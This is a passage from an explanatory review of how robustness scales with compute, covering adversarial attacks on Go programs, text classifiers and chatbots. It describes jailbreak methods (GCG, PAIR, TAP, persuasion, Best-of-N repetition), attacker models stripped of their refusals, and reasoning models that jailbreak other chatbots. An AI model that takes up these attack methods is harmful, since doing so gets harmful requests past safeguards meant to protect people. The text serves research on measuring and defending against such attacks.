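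Tseng and colleagues tested two more defences. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new defender. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the problem with large groups. A transformer lets distant points exchange information directly. The team trained one from scratch to the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals.

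| Defender | Newly trained attacker | Attacker's training compute, as share of defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, continued from the ninth round | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
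| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack and the separately trained ring attack work much less well once KataGo searches more deeply. The other ring attacks weaken more slowly as search increases. Tseng and colleagues compared them with games in which the defender plays a copy of itself, and found that the defender needs more extra search to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome the copy.

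Every defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the first two attackers in the table to KataGo's training, and by May their win rates had fallen from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. The new ring attacker that beat the May network took little additional training. It used 9% as much compute as KataGo's training, including the compute for the older attackers it was built from, and the additional training used only 0.7%. A person can use the new attack too, as the team's Go expert showed by beating the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third try.

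Over the nine rounds, learning to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, far less than the 5,114 it took to find them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap in the defence. So far the networks have not generalized well from one ring to the next and have had to learn each variant separately, though to a human the rings all look like the same trick with the same answer. The defence training also left the final network about 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go than the one it started from.

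The transformer result shows that the convolutional design isn't the cause. The 467% figure is a poor guide to how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer had relatively little training and the attacker inherited most of its own training from the original attack on KataGo. The new training took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer, so this attack also needed substantial compute.

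A network that combines both kinds of layer may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes one that lowered the original ring attacker's average chance of success from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future work. KataGo's training had already cut the same attacker's success rate to zero, yet later attackers still succeeded, so the 24% figure is weak evidence of how a new attacker would perform.

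### High ability without matching reliability

"Superhuman" describes results against opponents. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) contrasts superhuman play with perfect play, choosing an optimal move in every legal position. An exact solver can check every choice in Connect Four and Chomp, the paper's two games. Full-size Go has no such solver, so tests with trained attackers give only an upper bound on a program's reliability.

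Tseng and colleagues propose a less demanding standard. A program is "human-robust" if it never reaches a position where a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few moves, would reliably do much better. The defended programs are superhuman on average, but none meets this standard, because an amateur can avoid their losing mistakes practically every time.

As training made the transformer stronger at Go, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker, and so did a small convolutional network trained for comparison. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one very early KataGo network resisted a mid-training version of the attack better than its much stronger successors did. This seems to have been luck, because the network made many unnecessary defensive moves and some of them happened to save the group.

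Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for robustness because the programs are far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is inherently adversarial. If defences fail in Go, they argue, more open-ended tasks will probably be harder, which is why the case comes up in debates about overseeing future systems. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually fragile. A program that trains by playing itself meets only opponents with the same blind spots, so they don't exploit its misjudgment of rings. Training against a varied population of opponents might remove the problem, but neither team tried it on Go.

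The defending programs also stayed fixed while the attackers practised against them. A program that learned from its losses during the contest would be harder to beat, and so would one that the attacker couldn't query freely, although the human expert won without such access. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the experiments did not cover them.

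## How language models label text as the attacker spends more computing power

The programs that beat KataGo needed long training first, but fooling a text classifier takes less preparation. An attacker can try changes to a single text and keep the ones that push the classifier towards the wrong label. Each trial takes a known amount of arithmetic, so researchers can plot how often the labels are wrong against the computing power the attacker uses.

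Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, drew such curves for two families of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Pythia is an older family whose members share one design and one training set, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Qwen2.5 is newer, more capable and trained on far more text. The team replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion.

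| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy before any attack, smallest and largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98% to 99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86% to 97% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 61% to 71% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59% to 71% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% |
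| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 88% to 96% |

All three attacks add meaningless tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of the text. The simplest tries random tokens until the label changes or the computing budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the classifier's internal calculations to find better tokens over many rounds. BEAST builds its string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. The added tokens can't change the correct answer in the two artificial tasks, and the team checked by hand whether they did in a sample of texts from the other tasks. The attack success rate counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

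### Model size and attack compute

Making a model larger did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, going from 124 million weights to 6.7 billion raised the attack's success rate, and size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on "harmless" and film reviews but not on spam. Robustness did rise steadily with size in a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 chatbots refuse harmful questions. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chatbots, unlike the classifiers, had gone through safety training.

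The attacker's side was much more regular. Success rose smoothly with computing power, roughly as a straight line when the team plotted the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of compute. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute, then

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a

Suppose a = 1 and an attack works on 1% of texts. Ten times the compute raises that to 9%, a hundred times to 50%, and a thousand times to 91%. The success rate rises gradually, with no threshold at which the attack starts to work, so an attack that works on only 1% of texts could work on many more with more compute. The slope a was usually smaller for larger models, but larger Pythia models had steeper slopes than smaller ones under the BEAST attack on the spam task.

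*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different formula, a saturating exponential that climbs quickly and then levels off, to four kinds of attack on chatbots. Both formulas describe smooth growth over the range researchers tested, but they could give quite different forecasts beyond it.

### Why doubling both budgets favours the attacker

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but more computing power in total, because each round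 takes more computing power on a larger model.

To compare the two sides, the team worked out how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts, and plotted it against the compute spent on adversarial training. With both axes logarithmic, the points for each model size lie near a line with a slope below 1. In other words,

attack compute needed = c × (defence compute)^s, with s < 1

When s = 0.5, for example, a defender that doubles its computing power forces the attacker to use only 41% more to keep succeeding on 2% of texts. If the attacker also doubles its computing power, it succeeds on more than 2%. To hold the attacker at 2%, the defender would have to quadruple its computing power every time the attacker doubles.

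This comparison is about how the two budgets grow. The defender spends computing power once to protect the model on every text, whereas the attacker's figure is the computing power needed to attack one text. That amount may be acceptable to an attacker who needs only a single success, but too much for one who wants to get a million spam emails through.

The attacker's advantage might eventually reverse, because the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, meaning that an attacker needs more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues raise the possibility that, if this continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. But part of the upward shift occurs because every attack has to run the model, and larger models take more compute to run. The slope also stayed below 1 at every size, so the defender would have to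 keep building larger models to benefit. The slopes were even worse for the defender against a kind of attack not used in training.

The defence worked less well against attacks that differed more from the one used in training. Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker put the meaningless string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string was at the beginning. Similarly, new variants of an attack succeeded against the defended Go networks after training had stopped the old ones.

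### The computing power needed for a 50% risk

An attack that uses fewer steps can still use more computing power. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks by counting the arithmetic operations each used. They gave each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests. For each number of steps, they plotted the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computing power used per request.

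Each of these risk-compute curves gives a compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute spent per request at the first step where the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. The value is infinite if the attack doesn't reach half within ten steps. The attacks were GCG; PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure; and JailBroken, which picks from a fixed set of templates. The figures below are in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

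| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The most robust model depends on the attack. The ordinary Qwen3 model ranks first under GCG and fourth of five under PAIR. Its safety-trained version ranks first under PAIR, narrowly first under JailBroken, and third under GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks written in natural language, which GCG's strings of odd tokens don't resemble. Under PAIR, the ordinary version is harder to break than the safety-trained one when the attacker uses little computing power, but this reverses as the attacker uses more.

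However, the ranking was the same under all three attacks when the same team tested four successive training stages of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights. The most robust version was the one that had just learned to imitate example answers. Later training on preferences made the model easier to break, and training after that on tasks with checkable answers made it easier still. Under JailBroken, the compute needed to reach 50% risk fell from 52.4 to 40.9 and then to 25.7.

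From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest in the table, the computing power required rose 20-fold under GCG and 2.8-fold under JailBroken. Much of this contrast comes from how computing power is counted, so it doesn't show that size protects well against GCG and poorly against JailBroken. The larger model has about 15 times as many weights, and a single GCG step runs it on 128 candidate texts, so most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a bigger model. A JailBroken step runs the target only once, and its total also includes the computing power used by a judge model, whose size doesn't depend on the target.

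The success rates after ten steps are a useful check because they leave out the computing power needed to run the model. They fell with model size from 99% to 73% under GCG and from 99% to 94% under JailBroken. Size helped more against GCG, but by much less than the ratio of 20 to 2.8 suggests. Ten steps is also a short search for GCG, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128 steps, so "not reached" may only mean that the attack stopped too soon.

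### The shape of the curve under repeated tries

An attacker can also spend computing power by repeating a request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests to chatbots up to 10,000 times, with random changes to the surface of the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. With the random changes, it gave a harmful answer to 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000.

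For many models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N tries was close to a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

If we fit a curve of this form to Claude's figures for 100 and 10,000 tries, each tenfold increase in tries divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. That implies an attack success rate of 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

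Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is odd here. If each try at a request succeeds with a fixed probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They confirmed that individual requests follow this exponential pattern. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because requests differ so much in difficulty.

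A made-up set of 16 requests shows how this happens. Eight of them have a 10% chance of succeeding on each try, four have 1%, two have 0.1%, one has 0.01% and one has 0.001%. The table gives the chance that each kind of request has survived and the expected share of all 16 that have survived.

| Tries | p = 10% (8 requests) | p = 1% (4) | p = 0.1% (2) | p = 0.01% (1) | p = 0.001% (1) | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
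| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 65% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 90% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0003% |

Up to 10,000 tries, the average in the last column halves with every tenfold increase in tries, which is a power law. Each group's figure falls quickly after enough tries, but a smaller group of harder requests remains. Once only the hardest request is left, the average falls quickly too. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B broke faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

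Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the surviving share is then close to a constant times N^(−α), where a small α means many requests are very hard. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

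Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that strong attacks change the shape of the curve. In their formula the surviving share after k tries is approximately

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack has some minimum chance of succeeding on even the safest request, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Adding adversarial text to requests for the small model Llama-3.2-3B produced this crossover. A stronger GPT model under attack stayed close to the power law.

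Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this reading of the crossover. Using 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 random alterations of each, Biroli found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries, where doubling the tries removes 7% of the surviving requests, to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, where doubling removes three quarters of them. This fits a model in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. Very hard requests are then rarer than under a power law, so the exponent keeps rising. When fitted to 100 alterations, the bell-curve model predicted the surviving share at larger numbers to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

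In Biroli's account, the exponential part has the same cause as the last row of the table above. Any list of test requests has a hardest one, and once only that one is left, the average must fall exponentially. When Biroli used random subsets of the requests, the crossover came later in larger subsets, which is good evidence that the length of the list matters, at least for random alterations. This doesn't settle the dispute with Halder and colleagues, because they saw their crossover with optimised text such as GCG's, which Biroli's model doesn't cover. Repeating their experiment with a much longer list would help test whether the attack causes the crossover, since in that case it would stay at the same number of tries.

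The choice of judge also affects these curves a lot. On the same answers from a Qwen model, one automatic judge in Biroli's study flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. A human check confirmed 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The crossover came at around 100 tries with the first judge and, according to Biroli's model, would come at about 20,000 with the second. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar effect when the attacker repeats requests without changing them. The success rate appeared to reach 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but it was 50% when a model evaluated the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

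Biroli's drifting exponent is the best supported description so far for random alterations of a request, though the five models tested were all open and had 3 to 9 billion weights. Whichever formula is right, the curve depends on the mix of requests as well as on the chatbot. Adding a few very hard requests to a benchmark would make the same chatbot's curve flatter at large N.

### More thinking time for the defender

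Defenders can also spend more computing power, by letting a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before it replies. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. More reasoning made them more robust to a variety of attacks, without any adversarial training for those tasks. In many cases the attack success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased, but there were important exceptions.

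Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can also benefit from more reasoning, but only if the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. When the attacker could see those steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. That makes sense if harmful content in the reasoning counts as a failure, since longer reasoning leaves more room for it. A developer who hides the reasoning and one who displays it could therefore measure opposite trends on the same model.

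The benefit also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation at inference time helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the training data, and that it adds more robustness to models that are already robust. Extra computation is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training, because it works best on models that have already had some.

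### Concept labels read from a model's internal activity

The labels so far were all outputs, but researchers also try to read concepts from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and can approximately rebuild the activations from that list. Each position in the list is called a latent. People or other models label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might be labeled "sports results" and another "legal threats".

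In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how easily these readings change. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with existing autoencoders, and texts of 5 to 30 tokens, including harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews. A search method adapted from GCG replaced or added a single token. The team then measured the overlap between the sets of most active latents before and after the change. If each set has five latents and two appear in both, the overlap is 40%.

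After the one-token change, overlap with the original text's latents fell to roughly 20% to 30%. In a harder test, where the goal was to make the latents resemble those of an unrelated text, the search nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The team also targeted individual latents and could switch more than 60% of them on or off, or about 90% when only switching them off. The search consistently failed only at activating the latents that were least active to begin with, many of which probably never activate.

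Some of these changes may be correct, because replacing one word in a five-word headline can change what it is about. Li and colleagues ran two relevant checks. In the first, another language model replaced a word with a synonym, without searching for a damaging choice. Overlap still fell by about 30%, although none of the individual latents the team was tracking switched on or off. In the second, the team trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to detect broad concepts, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attack, these classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The activations therefore still contained the broad concept, even though the autoencoder's description of the text had largely changed. The second check covers only four broad concepts, so it can't show whether the finer ones should have stayed the same.

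Li and colleagues tested only single-token changes, with a fixed length of search for each type of attack. Overlap was about 70% for synonyms, which were chosen without a search, and 20% to 30% for tokens found by searching. These two points don't form a robustness curve, which would need results for changes of two, three or more tokens, or for the same single-token attack with increasing computing power. The team ran every experiment on one graphics processor and expects that longer searches would do more damage.

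## Chatbot refusals when the attacker is a more or less capable model

An attacker can be a language model that rephrases its request in response to each refusal, rather than a fixed search. Adversary strength is then the model's general ability, as measured by an ordinary test of knowledge. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of models with many different levels of ability in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*.

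### How the pairs competed

The attackers were 22 open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Safety-trained models usually refuse to attack other models, so the team first removed the refusals, in nearly all cases by retraining the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. Retraining changed each model's score by at most four percentage points. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

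Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. It could use PAIR, the rewriting attack, and up to three other methods. Of these, TAP develops several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones, PAP uses persuasion techniques such as emotional appeals, and Crescendo works up to the request over several messages. Attackers had 24 or 25 tries per request with each method. HarmBench's judge model, which took no part in the attacks, checked all the answers. One harmful answer to a request counted as a success. For each combination of attacker and target, the team kept the result of the most successful method.

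An attacker's success rate, averaged over targets, rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the score of the best attacker, and quickly beyond that.

### The capability-gap curve

The team defined the capability gap as the difference between the log-odds of two scores. If the attacker answers a share a of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and the target a share t,

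gap = log( a / (1 − a) ) − log( t / (1 − t) )

The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near the middle. Going from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.54 to the log-odds, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50, because the second step removes nearly all the remaining errors.

For each target, the team fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of a successful attack to the gap. They then left out four unusually robust Llama models and took a median line for forecasting. With ρ as the success rate,

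log( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The forecast is for a human attacker, who the team assumed would score 0.898. That score is 2.18 in log-odds, and a target's score of 0.95 is 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. For that gap, the formula predicts log-odds of success of −2.12, which is a success rate of 11%.

| Target's score | Gap for an attacker at 0.898 | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | +2.0 | 94% |
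| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

The line implies that if chatbots keep improving and people stay as they are, people will eventually almost never break them. It also implies that any chatbot that stays in use becomes easier to break as attackers improve. Against a target that scores 0.6, an attacker succeeds on 10% of requests if it scores 0.4, 31% if it scores 0.6, 71% if it scores 0.8 and 91% if it scores 0.9. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing existing systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. Improving chatbots also create a problem for developers who rely on human testers, since testers who can no longer break a model can't tell whether a stronger attacker could.

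### How far the forecast holds

The direction of the trend is well supported, but the numbers in the table are less reliable than they look. The intercept of −0.79 is hard to reconcile with the lines for individual targets in the paper's appendix. Excluding the same four Llama models, 19 of the 23 targets listed there have a positive intercept, so an equally capable attacker succeeds against them more than half the time. The median slope is 1.45 and the median intercept is 1.23. A line with those values gives a success rate of 77% at equal scores instead of 31%, 53% against a target at 0.95 instead of 11%, and 9% against one at 0.99 instead of 0.7%. The appendix seems to draw on fewer attack methods, but that should make its intercepts lower, so it doesn't explain the difference.

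The forecast also depends on how the gap is defined. Panfilov and colleagues tried several definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the data slightly better than the difference in log-odds, explaining 66% of the variation in an average target's results compared with 64%. Under the ratio definition, a human at 0.898 can never fall more than 0.11 behind, because no score can exceed 1. Human success would then hardly decline however capable the targets became, unless the fitted line were very steep. The team chose log-odds because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, which is reasonable, but none of their attackers scored above 0.62. The line also fits worst for some of the strongest targets, explaining only about 30% of the variation in success rates for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

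Results also vary between targets at the same capability gap. Going by each target's individual line, an attacker with the same score as its target succeeds about 95% of the time against Qwen2.5-32B, 18% against Llama-3.2-1B and under 2% against Llama-2-7B. The forecast excludes Llama-2-7B, the two larger Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the common trend. So a developer's choices about safety training can outweigh a large capability gap, at least against these attacks.

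Other limits concern the attackers. Their success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with the science and engineering parts. The team suspects that good attackers are persuasive. That is plausible, but the more capable models do better on nearly every test, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion. Weak attackers also failed some attempts because they didn't write a prompt in the required format.

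No people took part, so the human score is an assumption about how people would do on the test, and it is weak evidence of how well they can break chatbots. A person who finds a trick that works on one request can reuse it on the next, which these attackers could not do. A model trained to break chatbots might also be far more dangerous than one would expect from its MMLU-Pro score. More effective attack methods also gave steeper curves, and PAIR succeeded more often on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, than on HarmBench.

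### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) used a simpler set-up and reported a much higher overall success rate, 97.14%. Four reasoning models received written instructions to jailbreak a target, which means getting a chatbot to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. They then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine chatbots about each of 70 harmful requests. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

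That figure pools all 36 combinations of attacker and target. It means that 68 of the 70 requests got the maximum score at least once somewhere. If every combination had an independent 9.4% chance of success on each request, the pooled figure would be the same. The separate results are more informative:

| Model | Requests with at least one maximum score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 as attacker, any target | 90% |
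| Grok 3 Mini as attacker, any target | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as attacker, any target | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B as attacker, any target | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as target, any attacker | 90% |
| GPT-4o as target, any attacker | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B as target, any attacker | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as target, any attacker | 3% |

When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, the most compliant one, DeepSeek-V3, gave a maximum-score answer to only 4% of them. So the conversations clearly increased compliance, though they also gave the attacker ten chances instead of one.

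The results support the warning that capable models make good attackers, but they don't test the capability-gap curve, because Hagendorff and colleagues did not relate success to any measure of ability. Such a comparison might mislead, since a low score here can mean that the attacker refused or misunderstood the task. Qwen3 235B often revealed its next tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attackers also kept their safety training, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation on ethical grounds once the target had started giving harmful answers. Panfilov and colleagues had tried to remove such refusals from their attackers beforehand.

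### What happens to a comparison when the attacker changes

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study of newer models, shows how hard it is to compare targets over time. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and Fable 5.1 some months later. By then the original attacker was no longer the strongest available, so Franco replaced it. Both attackers were open Qwen models with their refusals removed.

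| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Success with tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success with one persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both methods together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

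Attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, but the attacker was also different, and a better attacker raises the success rate even if the target is just as robust. The slope of the capability-gap curve, 1.73, gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If the first attacker scored 60% on MMLU-Pro, a second attacker scoring about 75% would raise success from 2.7% to 8.2% against an unchanged target. To produce the whole rise under persuasion, from 0.4% to 7.6%, the second attacker would need to score about 89%. This is only an illustration, because the slope comes from older models and a different number of tries, but it shows that an ordinary improvement in the attacker could account for the combined result.

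Franco acknowledges the problem and gives three reasons to think the target changed as well. One is that the success rate of tree search attacks on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not make a target safer. This is good evidence that something about the target changed, though it concerns one category that moved the other way. Another reason is that the two attackers are similar in size and lineage, but this is weak because Franco replaced the older attacker for having fallen behind.

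The remaining argument is that a better attacker should help both methods about equally, but the increase was far larger for persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues found different slopes for different methods, so there is no reason to expect equal effects. However, the stronger methods had the steeper slopes and PAP was the weakest, so it would be surprising if a better attacker alone caused a jump mainly in PAP. Fable 5.1 is probably more vulnerable to persuasive framing than Fable 5, but by an unknown amount. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model would show how much of the increase came from the attacker, but Franco had not done this.

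Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so their results are easier to compare. Most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search still came from not replying to many attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, the two models were nearly equal. Not replying prevents harm as well as a refusal does, but it makes the success rate a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models regardless of how many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but not when more had to agree.

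### Failing to recognise harm and failing to refuse

All these studies count harmful answers, but a harmful answer is a failure of the concept "harmful" only if the chatbot misclassified the request as harmless. The chatbot may instead have classified the request correctly and answered anyway.

Some of the answers suggest the classification was right. Franco read a sample of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with a refusal, or with a defensive or educational framing, before supplying what the attacker wanted. In one, the model declined to help because the request would be emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. But such phrases may just be habits of wording, so researchers have also looked for the concept in models' activations.

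*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averages a model's activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Removing it from a chatbot's activations largely stopped the chatbot from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the chatbot refuse harmless ones. Many researchers took this direction to represent harmfulness as well as refusal.

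Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction from the activations at the last token of the user's request and another from those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first token, but those for other accepted requests at the second. The model therefore seemed to represent the harm but still fail to refuse.

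To check what the directions do, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" isn't refusing to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly brings out words typical of refusals. "No" is such a word and could have appeared however the model classified the request, so the result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. The change to "Certainly" is still good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the classification.

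A detector built from the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time on persuasive jailbreaks of a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. So the Qwen2 model contained a good deal of information about harm even when it gave harmful answers.

It is less clear whether the harmfulness signal is present during the attacks that Panfilov and colleagues used. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end of the request in most models. *JBShield* (2025) reports that models still registered harmful meaning in jailbreak prompts, including those written by PAIR. By contrast, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *HARC* that PAIR's prompts suppressed the harmfulness signal in Llama-3.1-8B but left the refusal signal active. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal and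 left the harmfulness signal active, while an attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both.

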